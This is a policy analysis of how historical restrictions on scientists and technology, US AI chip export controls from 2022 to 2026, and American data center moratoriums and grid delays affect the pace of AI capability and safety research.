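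Related studies help separate the effect of losing famous scientists from the effect of losing many scientists. Waldinger found that doctoral students suffered when their eminent supervisors left Germany, but that colleagues who stayed behind did not become less productive (described in Borjas and Doran, 2012, *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*). Pierre Azoulay and others found that when star scientists died, their coauthors published much less. A star's departure seems to hurt students and close collaborators more than the rest of the department. AI safety is a young field with few experienced supervisors, so it could be especially vulnerable to losing them.

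Other countries gained some of what Germany lost. Petra Moser, Alessandra Voena and Waldinger estimated in 2014 that American patents rose by 31 percent in the fields of chemists who had fled to the United States from Nazi Germany.

### The immigration quotas of the 1920s

American quotas in 1921 and 1924 limited immigration by nationality. The 1924 law set each country's quota at 2 percent of the number of its people who lived in the United States in 1890, before most immigrants from eastern and southern Europe arrived. It exempted professors and students because Congress wanted to keep out unskilled workers.

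The exemption did not work well. *Immigration and Innovation* (Moser, Parsa and San, 2025) traces the careers of more than 80,000 American scientists. Before 1924, scientists arrived from southern and eastern Europe in similar numbers to those from the north and west. Afterwards, arrivals from the south and east fell far behind, and by 1955 the United States had lost an estimated 1,164 scientists from those regions, or about 38 a year. Roughly two thirds of them would have come as students or professors. A modern visa rule that exempted AI safety researchers might also deter many of them, particularly if they could not be sure of qualifying or of bringing their families.

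To measure the effect on invention, Moser and colleagues identified fields in which eastern and southern Europeans had been prominent before the quotas. After 1924, American scientists produced about 30 percent fewer patents in those fields relative to others. There was no similar fall among scientists in Canada, which had no such quotas. (The paper's conclusion gives a figure of roughly two thirds, which does not match its main results.) If a field of AI research slowed by 30 percent, a milestone 24 months away would arrive about ten months late.

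The absent scientists would themselves have produced only about 6 percent of the missing patents. Around 80 percent of the total loss came from lower productivity among the people who worked in these fields, and the rest came from there being fewer of them. Americans who had collaborated with eastern and southern Europeans patented less, which suggests that they missed the exchange of ideas. Scientists in affected fields who were already in the country before 1924 produced about 10 percent fewer patents. The gap first became clear in 1927–29, was widest in the late 1930s and had halved by 1950.

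The total may still be too high. The paper's totals are 21,674 missing patents and 568 missing physical scientists, or 38 patents for each scientist. Each scientist would have produced only two or three patents personally, so each would have had to add about 36 to other people's output. The Canadian comparison makes it less likely that these fields were declining everywhere, but something else could have held them back in the United States.

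Much of this loss was also a loss to science as a whole. Some Jewish scientists went to Palestine, where they helped to build new universities, but only 15 arrived in the peak year of 1925, and then about two a year until 1950. Moser and colleagues believe only a few of the missing scientists found refuge in any country. Many people who could not leave eastern Europe were later murdered. By contrast, an AI researcher who fails to get a visa today can usually work somewhere else.

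### Soviet mathematicians in America

The collapse of the Soviet Union allows the opposite test. More than 1,000 Soviet mathematicians emigrated after it, many to the United States. They had worked in isolation for decades and had different strengths from American mathematicians. In the late 1980s, Soviet mathematicians published 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 in statistics. Borjas and Doran could therefore compare Americans whose specialties overlapped heavily with Soviet ones to those whose specialties did not.

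The newcomers crowded out the Americans most like them. Based on their earlier careers, the most exposed quarter of American mathematicians were expected to publish 5,062 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, but they published 4,015, about 21 percent fewer. They also became less likely to write outstanding papers and more likely to move to weaker universities or stop publishing. The least exposed quarter did better than expected. Total output, including the 371 papers a year that the émigrés wrote in the United States, was 9,245 papers a year, compared with a predicted 9,482. The difference was not statistically significant.

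Borjas and Doran attribute this to a nearly fixed number of jobs in mathematics. Between 1990 and 1994, the number of full-time faculty with doctorates in departments that train mathematicians rose only from 6,008 to 6,147. A department that hired a distinguished Russian usually did so instead of hiring someone else. The number of papers is a crude measure of output, since a Russian's paper may have contained ideas that no American would have had. But the study shows that adding talented people does not always increase a field's output, so removing some may not reduce it much.

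Under the quotas, by contrast, American scientists appear to have done worse without their foreign colleagues. This may be partly because industrial inventors did not compete for a fixed number of professorships. AI companies are somewhere in between, since they can afford to hire but their researchers compete for chips, much as mathematicians competed for jobs. If an ordinary researcher leaves, a colleague can use the chips, but losing someone whose knowledge nobody else has would probably set the remaining researchers back, as the quotas seem to have done.

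Nonprofit safety groups have tight budgets, so they are more like mathematics departments. If a visa rule kept out one applicant, they would often hire the next, who might be only slightly less suitable. That would limit the damage, provided there was another applicant to hire.

### Visa limits and hiring abroad

The H-1B is the main American visa for skilled foreign workers. Congress let the annual cap for companies fall from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, and in years with too many applications the government chose among them by lottery. Glennon (2020) used the lower cap and the lotteries to study multinational companies in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* The lotteries are especially good evidence because which companies got more of the visas they wanted was determined by chance alone.

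*Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, reports that after the cap on skilled-worker visas fell, companies dependent on them increased their foreign staff by 27 percent more than other companies did. For each visa refused, the average multinational hired 0.4 people abroad, and the companies with the most international operations hired 0.9. They expanded mainly in China, India and Canada, and the effect was strongest in companies that did a lot of research.

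These figures can be applied to the earlier simulation, in which a company that lost the best 20 percent of its researchers reached a milestone 5.4 months later. The delay would be about three months if the company replaced 40 percent of them abroad with equally good people, and about two weeks if it replaced 90 percent. Both estimates may be too low, because equally good people are hard to find and researchers often learn best by working side by side. A person refused a visa may also join a competitor, which Glennon's figures do not measure.

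Whether such a rule favors safety research depends on who can hire abroad. Suppose frontier companies and nonprofit safety groups each lose a tenth of their researchers, and the pace of work falls in proportion to staff. A company that replaces nine in ten of them abroad ends up with 1 percent fewer researchers, so it reaches a milestone 24 months away about a week late. A safety group with a single office replaces nobody and slows by 10 percent. The safety ratio for nonprofit research would be about 0.91.

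The H-1B program avoids some of this because, as Glennon notes, universities, nonprofits and research laboratories are exempt from the cap. The experience of the 1920s suggests that a formal exemption may not be enough, but it is much better than none. The exemption would not help safety researchers at AI companies, who face the same limits as their colleagues in capability research.

### Delay, relocation and protective work

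Few of these restrictions clearly delayed a technology worldwide.

| Restriction | Effect where it applied | Effect worldwide | Effect on protective work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption exports | Foreign users of American browsers waited about five years | Little delay to the technology | Direct harm, some of it lasting until 2015 |
| Satellite exports | Slow licensing and lost orders for some years | Probably little delay; some work moved to Europe | Discouraged joint investigation of failures |
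| Nuclear rules and permits | Five or more extra years per plant, only partly because of regulation | Slower growth, though other countries kept building | Some safer plants, but more coal and gas |
| Nazi dismissals | Lasting loss to German departments | Partly offset by gains in the United States | Not measured |
| Immigration quotas | About 30 percent fewer patents in affected fields | Probably a real loss, because few of the scientists found refuge | Not measured |
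| H-1B limits | Fewer foreign staff in the United States | Probably small, because companies hired 0.4 to 0.9 people abroad per refusal | Not measured; nonprofits exempt |

These restrictions had the most effect where people had no alternative. American utilities could not build their reactors in France, and most of the scientists kept out in the 1920s did not find another refuge. Satellite buyers and multinational companies had alternatives and used them. AI chips are therefore a promising target for a government that wants delay, because very few companies can make the most advanced ones, but researchers are a poor target because several countries would welcome them. How much delay a government could get by restricting data centers depends on how many other countries have spare electricity and would let foreign companies use it.

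Export controls tended to hinder protective work when officials could not separate it from dangerous uses of the same technology. Strong encryption protected both shoppers and spies, and an explanation of a rocket failure could help improve a missile. The controls on both applied regardless of who wanted the technology or why. Safety research will often look much like capability research, so an exemption for it would have to rely on something officials can check, such as who employs the researcher or who receives the results.

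## Export controls on AI chips since 2022

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, so there are four years of evidence on how export controls affect AI development. The controls affect developers that were already behind, so they can delay Chinese models without delaying the world's first dangerous AI system, which an American company is more likely to build.

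### The rules from 2022 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports for the Commerce Department, issued the first rule on October 7, 2022. It covered advanced chips, computers containing them and the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with two chips for China, the A800 and H800, which stayed within the limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. A year later, BIS (2023) tightened the limits to cover both, and Nvidia switched to the much slower H20. In December 2024, BIS added more chipmaking equipment and the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set up a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled the weights of some AI models (the numbers a model learns in training), but the government never enforced it.

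Policy on Nvidia's sales to China then reversed several times. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of the H20 by requiring a license. It relented in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales. Later that year President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, which is about six times as fast as the H20. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect on January 15. Officials now review applications for chips up to the H200's level case by case, but still refuse faster chips by default.

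The US approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but this time China restricted imports because it wants to depend less on American technology, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report. About 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were held up in Hong Kong in November. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

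Chinese companies could still rent restricted chips in other countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) limited this from November 19. Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a foreign data center that will provide a significant amount of computing to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centers that already do so have 90 days to get a license. Exporters also need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where officials see a high risk that chips will be diverted. Sales to American companies operating there are exempt if exporters report them. The rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule.

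The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This official measure is a chip's speed multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H200s.

The government has also wavered over which buyers to restrict. In November 2025, BIS (2025) suspended a rule that applied some controls to affiliates of blacklisted companies. The suspension was due to end on November 9, 2026, unless the government extended it.

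### How much compute China has lost

Estimates of China's compute are rough and soon go out of date. In early 2025, Epoch AI found that China had about 15 percent of the combined performance of the large AI clusters it knew of, and the United States had about 75 percent. Its list covered only a tenth to a fifth of the world total, and Chinese companies have good reason not to disclose restricted chips.

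Chinese chipmakers were far from meeting demand. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each had matched an H100, they would have given China only about an eighth of the compute OpenAI had in 2025. That December, Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026. Huawei has probably raised its output since, but the controls on equipment and memory make that harder.

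Smugglers supplied some of the difference. SemiAnalysis, a firm that sells data on the chip industry, estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts in total have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about 1.1 million chips of the H200's generation. The figure is second-hand, but even half as many chips would be several times Huawei's estimated output for 2025.

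Renting computing power also seems to have been important. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that customers or suppliers delayed or cancelled after the November rule. It expects Chinese developers to do more of their training in China and use foreign data centers to serve customers.

Beijing is causing part of the present shortage by keeping out H200 chips that are waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 has more memory than an H100 and calculates about as fast, so the waiting chips equal roughly a third of OpenAI's compute in 2025. If China let them in, Chinese developers would gain more compute than from several years of Huawei production at its 2025 rate.

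### The gap between American and Chinese models

American developers have built every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI, and the best Chinese models have been seven months behind on average. The gap has varied between four and 14 months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures how far a Chinese AI model lags by finding when an American model first reached the same ability. It estimates ability with a statistical method that assumes a model's chance of answering a question correctly depends only on the difference between the model's ability and the question's difficulty. By this method, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* found that the leading Chinese model of April 2026 was about eight months behind. On the tests that DeepSeek had chosen to report, the model was about two months behind.

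CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included two that developers could not have trained on, so its figure is more trustworthy than DeepSeek's. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the controls, so an independent check is useful. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01 (2026), provides one for Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot announced in July 2026.

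| Chinese model | Tests | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best available since 2023 | Epoch AI's index | 7 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI's | About 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | DeepSeek's | About 2 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch AI's index, as calculated by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis's index, as calculated by scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

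The Artificial Analysis index gives more than half its weight to agent tasks and short coding problems, where Kimi K3 is strong. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) concluded that the gap between the top American and Chinese models had "closed almost completely". The gap in dangerous capabilities may be larger than the indexes suggest. Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2 percent in a joint British and American test of hacking ability, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

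All the figures in the table measure the time since an American model could first do what the Chinese model does now. Chinese developers may take longer to match today's best American model. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and scaling01 expects Chinese developers to match it nine to 11 months after its launch.

The same lead in months is also a larger gap in ability when progress is faster. When time horizons doubled every seven months, a seven-month lead meant the leader's models could do tasks twice as long. scaling01 now puts the doubling time at about four months. At that rate, a seven-month lead means tasks about 3.4 times as long.

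### How much of the gap comes from the controls

American companies had a head start, more money and more chips before the first rule, so Chinese companies would be somewhat behind even without the controls. ChatGPT appeared less than eight weeks after that rule, so there is almost no earlier record from which to estimate how far behind Chinese chatbots would have been without it. The early controls also had little immediate effect, since Chinese developers kept the chips they had and could legally buy H800s for another year.

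Other factors make the gap look smaller than it is. Chinese developers learn from American papers and products, and Anthropic has traced attempts to copy its models' abilities (distillation) to Chinese laboratories. American companies may also have stronger unreleased models. For example, Anthropic's employees were using a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, six weeks before its launch.

The gap between Chinese and American developers sets a rough upper limit on the delay caused by the controls. If Chinese developers would at best have matched American ones without the controls, the delay cannot exceed the gap, which is about five months for abilities like Kimi K3's and perhaps nine to 11 months for those of Mythos Preview. The lower limit is close to zero. In Gan's model, removing a fifth of a follower's compute delays it by only about three weeks, because it gets most of its progress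 from the leader.

A deeper cut would cause a longer delay. Whitfill's model assumes that developers learn nothing from one another. In it, permanently halving compute causes a 10.5-month delay when compute grows 2.2-fold a year. That is as long as the longest of these recent gaps, so if the controls did halve Chinese compute, learning from American developers must have made up for much of the loss. The controls seem most likely to have delayed Chinese models by two to six months, though a delay of only a few weeks is also consistent with the evidence. They probably haven't delayed the first model anywhere with a given ability.

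### Compute shortages, efficient algorithms and domestic chips

The best evidence that the controls worked comes from Chinese developers. In a 2024 interview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's resources, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount of compute to research. Both wanted more chips and so had a reason to exaggerate the shortage, but they were also admitting a weakness to customers and competitors.

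Epoch AI's estimates of training compute are consistent with these complaints. Training Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, one of the best Chinese models of late 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations. GPT-5 took perhaps 16 times as many, and xAI's Grok 4 about 120 times as many. The American figures are speculative, but only a very large error would remove the difference.

Some people say that scarcity made Chinese developers more efficient, and the same numbers support this. With a small fraction of the compute, Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 on Epoch AI's index, against 150 for GPT-5. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, and its engineers rewrote low-level software to get around the chips' slow connections. But developers value efficiency even without a shortage, and distillation may explain some of the gains. DeepSeek also published its methods, so if the controls did speed up algorithmic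 progress, they did so in both countries, and American companies could apply the methods to far more chips. Half of the past algorithmic advances in the study described earlier needed no more than eight H100s, which is a reason to doubt that a chip shortage would stop such work.

The controls' effect on Chinese chips is clearer. When American chips are scarce or might suddenly become unavailable, Chinese companies have reason to test Huawei's, even if they are slower. Beijing's refusal to admit most of the H200s gives them more reason. But China was already subsidizing its chip industry before 2022, so the controls at most accelerated an existing policy.

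A new chip factory takes four to five years to build, so the first ones that China began in response to the 2022 rule should open in 2026 or 2027. Many forecasters expect AI to take over AI research at about the same time. The controls may therefore have caused most of their delay while AI was relatively weak, and may cause less as Chinese factories catch up. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment are meant to keep those factories from catching up, and Chinese companies' demand for H200s suggests that they had not yet found a good substitute.

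### Safety research in China

Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks. None of them tested for anything relevant to safety, such as dangerous abilities in hacking, biology or chemistry, according to scaling01, who also thinks American companies test much more thoroughly. In the summer of 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven companies on safety and gave the two Chinese ones, DeepSeek and Zhipu AI, an F. The best American grade was Anthropic's C+. These grades depend partly on what a company publishes, so they may not reflect safety work that Chinese developers keep private.

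Chinese developers do some testing. Chinese law requires them to assess chatbots before releasing them to the public, mainly for banned content. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, also signed voluntary commitments to test their models for safety.

It is hard to say whether the controls slow this work more than capability research. Suppose they halve a developer's compute and managers keep the same split. With an elasticity of one half, capability research runs at 71 percent of its former pace. Using the two elasticities for safety research from the first example, the results are:

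| Elasticity of safety research | Pace of safety research | Safety ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 85 percent | 1.20 |
| 0.8 | 57 percent | 0.81 |

Managers may not keep the same split of chips between capabilities and safety research. Lin's remark suggests that Alibaba served its customers first and gave researchers the remaining chips. A team looking for dangerous behavior in a model has trouble competing for those chips with a team trying to match the latest American release. Chinese capabilities researchers can also make up some of the lost progress by copying American models, which would lower the safety ratio. Safety researchers can read American papers, but they cannot study the internals of a closed American model.

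The rules make it easier for small Chinese safety groups to rent chips abroad than to buy them. A group that rents a few dozen is far below the November rule's threshold of about 760 H200s, unless its cloud provider also supplies other Chinese customers with enough chips to reach it. To sell chips under the January rule, a supplier must have an American laboratory test each shipment and show that the buyer will keep unauthorized users out. These fixed costs are trivial on an order from Alibaba, but a supplier may not find them worth paying to sell eight chips to a university.

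The November rule also exempts computing for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products in an online store, because officials think these systems pose less of a threat. The rule's summary includes no similar exemption for safety research. The recommender exemption shows that officials are willing to treat uses of a chip differently when they think they can check how it is being used.

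Slower progress on Chinese models could also hold back safety researchers elsewhere who rely on open-weight models. The best open-weight models have been about four months behind closed ones since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, and the controls may have lengthened that gap. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was by far the largest open-weight model in July, but few researchers could have used it easily. Storing its 2.8 trillion parameters at one byte each would fill the memory of 20 H200s.

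Delaying such models also delays criminals' access to them. Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026) warns that some foreign models may have fewer safeguards than American ones.

### More chips for American developers

The controls do not directly slow American developers, and they probably speed them up slightly by leaving them more chips. The January rule follows the same reasoning. It requires exporters to certify that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity from similar or better chips for American users. It also limits a product's sales to China to half of its sales in the United States, so at most a third of the units sold in the two countries can go to China.

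The benefit depends on how many chips change hands. Epoch AI's figures for OpenAI imply that the world had compute equal to between 11 and 17 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are about 4 or 5 percent of the total. If chips kept out of China raised American developers' compute by 5 percent, and that compute otherwise grew 2.2-fold a year, the developers would reach milestones about three weeks earlier.

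For a milestone 24 months away, the ratio for American safety researchers would then be 0.97 if their work did not depend on compute at all, and 1 if it depended on compute as much as capability research does and managers kept the same split of compute between the two. The loss is small, but it means a policy sometimes described as a way to slow AI may bring the most advanced systems slightly closer.

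The November rule could have a similar effect, because foreign data centers that lose Chinese customers will look for new ones, including American developers.

### Whether a longer lead goes to safety

Supporters of the controls sometimes argue that a longer lead makes AI safer, because American developers could then slow down near dangerous capabilities without losing to China. Jensen's race model gives this argument some support, but in Gan's model the extra time helps only if the leader slows down.

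There are small signs that companies use the time before a release for safety. scaling01 estimates that more thorough testing by American companies could add another month to the gap between American and Chinese models. scaling01 also suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back their strongest models in the summer of 2026, though mainly because of legal uncertainty about models that could help with hacking or weapons. Both examples concern delayed releases, and nothing suggests that the companies paused capability research in the meantime.

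An American AI company's closest competitor is usually another American company. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 Sol 30 days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, when the best Chinese models were months behind. Chip controls don't lengthen that lead over OpenAI. If Anthropic had stopped capability research for five months to work on safety, it would have fallen behind OpenAI while staying ahead of the Chinese company Moonshot.

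The government could solve this problem by slowing all American developers together, and a longer lead would give it more room to do so. In Gan's model, though, even halving the growth of a follower's research capacity adds only about a month. So the controls might make a joint American slowdown a little longer or easier to justify, but they don't cause one.

BIS justified the January rule as necessary to keep America's technological superiority, and BIS (2026) presented the November rule as a way to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions. The government has not described the controls as a way to gain time for safety research. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) found that both countries were still racing to build more powerful models while voicing concern about the dangers. American developers' behavior so far gives little reason to assume that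 their lead produces extra safety work.

### Joint safety research

American export law does not cover published research, so American and Chinese scientists can write papers together and discuss them at conferences. Sharing chips, unpublished technical details or access to a model is more difficult. Working with an organization on the Entity List, the government's export blacklist, adds legal risk.

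The US Entity List now includes two Chinese organizations that had taken part in international AI safety work. Zhipu AI signed the safety commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, the only company from mainland China among the original signatories. The US added it to the list in January 2025, alleging that it had helped China's military modernize. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted Western and Chinese scientists for talks on AI safety in March 2024, was added in March 2025. The listings don't prohibit talking with either organization, but a cautious university lawyer might still advise against a joint project.

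The chip rules have become slightly less of an obstacle to sharing models. The AI Diffusion Rule had created a category for model weights, so a future decision to enforce that rule could have required a license to send a closed American model's weights to a foreign safety researcher. The November rule removed that category. But developers guard those weights as trade secrets and were unlikely to send them to China anyway.

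A joint project would also face the problem satellite makers had in the 1990s, because advice that made a Chinese model safer might also make it a better product. Tests for dangerous abilities are easier to share, because a developer can run them without learning how to make its model more capable. Chinese open-weight models make sharing them partly unnecessary, since British and American officials could test Kimi K3 themselves without waiting for Moonshot to publish safety results.

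## Data center permits and power supply

A shortage of data centers would leave American developers with less compute, whereas chip controls leave them with slightly more. In 2026, American voters and officials restricted many new data centers, mostly because residents worried about electricity bills, water and noise. Developers were already waiting years for grid connections.

### From an empty site to working chips

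A developer first needs land that the local government has zoned for industry. In September 2025, for example, the council of Harwood, North Dakota, rezoned 320 acres of farmland for a data center (Greenwood, 2026, *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*). The developer then needs environmental permits, mostly from the state, for things like exhaust from gas turbines and backup generators. Federal law gives officials up to a year after an application is complete to decide on permits for the largest sources of air pollution.

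Connecting to the grid usually takes the longest. Engineers study whether existing lines and substations can carry the extra load, and the utility then builds what is missing. *A Framework for Streamlining Large Load Interconnection* (Powell, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites a developer who, not long ago, could get electricity almost anywhere in the country within a year. He now sells space two or three years before it is ready, while upgrades and connection may take five to seven years or more. The trade magazine Electrical Contractor puts the average wait for a 100-megawatt connection in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data center market, at seven years.

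Many requests in the queue to connect to the grid will never become data centers, because developers apply in several places and build wherever they can get power first. Powell and colleagues report that, by some estimates, developers file ten requests for every data center they eventually build. The Texas queue reached about 410 gigawatts in April 2026, and a gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor.

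| Step | Who controls it | Typical time in 2026 | What holds it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and zoning | Town or county | Months | Local opposition and moratoriums |
| Environmental permits | Mostly the state | Months to about a year | State pauses |
| Grid connection | Utility and grid operator | Up to seven years or more | Long queues and missing lines |
| Large transformers | Manufacturers | Two to four years | Too few factories |
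| On-site power plant | Developer, with a state air permit | Two to three years | Scarce equipment |
| Buildings | Developer | One to two years | Labor and equipment |

The times for power plants and buildings are Epoch AI's lead times from the simulations section. Many of these steps overlap, since a developer can order transformers while it waits for a grid connection. A one-year moratorium therefore delays a project by a full year if it was otherwise ready to build, but by less if it was waiting for electricity anyway and keeps its place in the queue.

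### Ballots and moratoriums

Voters decided 47 local measures about data centers in 2026 through November 13, and 46 of the results limited development, according to *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026* (McCauley, 2026). Voters in 10 states decided 41 of the measures on November 3, including 21 in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists outright bans in five Ohio communities, including Granville and Piqua. Four others, including Defiance, banned only data centers that use more than 25 megawatts. Some measures elsewhere were only advisory.

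Harwood was the exception on November 3, when its voters rejected stricter reviews of large developments by 325 to 105. The reviews would not have applied to the data center already approved there. Three more towns scheduled votes for December: Clarksville, Arkansas, on bonds to finance a data center; Hollis, Maine, on a 180-day moratorium; and Mandan, North Dakota, on a ban on data centers of 25 megawatts or more.

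On July 14, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium when Governor Kathy Hochul paused state environmental permits for new "hyperscale" (very large) data centers for up to a year. The legislature had passed its own one-year moratorium, but she acted by executive order instead, according to Hughes (2026), in *Hochul puts one-year pause on large data centers in New York State*. Bisnow's *N.Y. Governor Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium, Halting $10B Of Development* (2026) values the affected projects at $10 billion. In her press release, WebWire's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers*, Hochul promised to use the pause to write rules that protect electricity customers and bring local communities money from new development, so she evidently expects building to resume.

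Other states may follow. Legislators in 14 states proposed statewide moratoriums in early 2026, and Maine's failed by one vote in its House, according to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026*. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock 2026) reports that the incoming governors of Georgia and Maine have called for pauses. During her campaign, the incoming governor of Texas urged her predecessor to impose a pause until the legislature could act. *The Coming Data Center Slowdown Might be Good for AI Developers* (MacCarthy and Klaus 2026) cites an estimate that 41 percent of planned capacity is in states that back a pause. But states that back a pause may not enact one, and Texas in particular has a lot of investment to lose.

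### Federal efforts to speed up connections

The federal government is trying to get data centers connected faster. In June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered six regional grid operators to justify or reform their rules for connecting large users. These operators serve nearly two thirds of American electricity demand. The orders do not themselves change any operator's rules, according to Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection*. Majkut, Garcia and Gilchrist, in *Large Load Reform*, compared each operator's rules with each of FERC's five goals and found them plausibly good enough in only 6 of 30 cases. They expect reform to be piecemeal and to take several years.

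PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to parts of Illinois, wanted to be able to cut power to large users that had not arranged matching new generation. In October, FERC rejected most of this plan, partly because it intruded on the states' authority (Howland, 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM then proposed to study new users and new power plants together in a one-year review (Howland, 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). This could shorten the study, but the utility would still have to build the lines, and FERC cannot overrule a town's zoning decision.

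### What the counts of blocked projects measure

The available counts use different definitions, so they do not show whether opposition is stopping more projects over time.

| Quarter of 2026 | Counted by | Projects | Value | What counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Data Center Watch | At least 75 | $130 billion | Blocked or delayed by local opposition |
| Second | Data Center Watch | 45 | $68 billion | Blocked or delayed by local opposition |
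| Third | Relae | 16 | $64 billion | Canceled after community opposition |

The second-quarter figures come from TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch sells its project-level data, and its free summary gives no minimum length for a delay, so a postponed hearing might count as much as a years-long lawsuit. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, reports that local governments formally refused seven of the 16 projects in Relae's narrower count and stopped four with zoning bans, while developers withdrew the other five. Relae counted seven cancellations in the same quarter of 2025.

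These published totals are in dollars, so how much compute they represent depends on whether they include chips. A gigawatt of data center capacity costs very roughly $12 billion without chips or $50 billion with them. On those figures, the projects canceled in the third quarter would have totaled between 1.3 and 5.3 gigawatts. By comparison, a single Ohio project for OpenAI is planned to reach 8 gigawatts, according to Axios' *The data center era that's reshaping America* (2026).

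Spending gives a rough idea of how much companies are building. MacCarthy and Klaus cite a forecast by the research firm Gartner that the industry will spend $7 trillion on infrastructure through 2030, or $700 billion every six months if spread evenly over five years. Data Center Watch's total for the first half of 2026 was $198 billion, 28 percent of that six-month figure. The real loss must be much smaller, because companies would have spent the $198 billion over several years and will still build many of the delayed projects. Some of the others might never have found a grid connection or a customer.

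Rapid growth in chip sales also makes up for losses quickly. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. At that rate, a 10 percent fall in sales sets the industry back by about six weeks. If chips are scarcer than places to put them, even a developer that loses a site may lose little compute, because it can install its chips elsewhere.

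### Other states, gas turbines and foreign sites

A data center needs electricity and a fast internet connection but does not have to be near its customers, and it employs few people once it is running. Developers can therefore move a project more easily than companies in most other industries can. In spring 2026, a few months before New York's moratorium, commissioners in Box Elder County, Utah, voted unanimously to advance a 40,000-acre data center (*Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers*, The Regulatory Review, 2026). A developer that has already applied in several states may lose only a few months by switching to its second choice.

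Jamison (2026), in *Power, Politics, and the Changing Geography of America's Data Centers*, expects developers that move to end up in less suitable places and wait longer for electricity. If many of them choose the same few states, the queues there will grow.

Developers can also generate their own electricity. Majkut and colleagues cite a SemiAnalysis forecast that companies will build data centers with more than 40 gigawatts of on-site power. They also cite another firm's list of 28 gigawatts of gas plants in development for this purpose. Many of those plants may never be finished. According to CSIS's *From Bottlenecks to Breakthroughs*, the grid operator for much of the Great Plains takes at most 90 days to study some projects that bring their own generation.

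Developers can generate power on site to avoid waiting for a slow utility, but this doesn't help if the town opposes the data center. Gas turbines also need air permits, so using them doesn't avoid New York's moratorium, which covers state environmental permits. Developers that leave the grid queue may still have to wait for a manufacturer to supply the turbines.

State and federal governments would find it harder to stop companies from building data centers abroad. The November chip rule still lets American companies equip data centers in countries such as Malaysia and Brazil, but building in another American state will usually be easier. A national moratorium, which some leading House Democrats want, would remove that option and give companies a much stronger reason to go abroad.

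### Equipment shortages and the fall in AI shares

Some delays that look like permit problems have other causes. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that up to half of that year's planned capacity could be delayed. This figure is weak evidence about the effect of moratoriums, because most sites due to open in 2026 would have needed zoning approval well before that year's moratorium votes. Quartz (2026) describes slow grid queues, equipment that takes years to obtain and transmission lines that take a decade to build as separate problems that developers face at the same time. Solving one may not speed up a project. For instance, if a transformer will not arrive until 2029, getting a permit in 2026 instead of 2027 saves no time.

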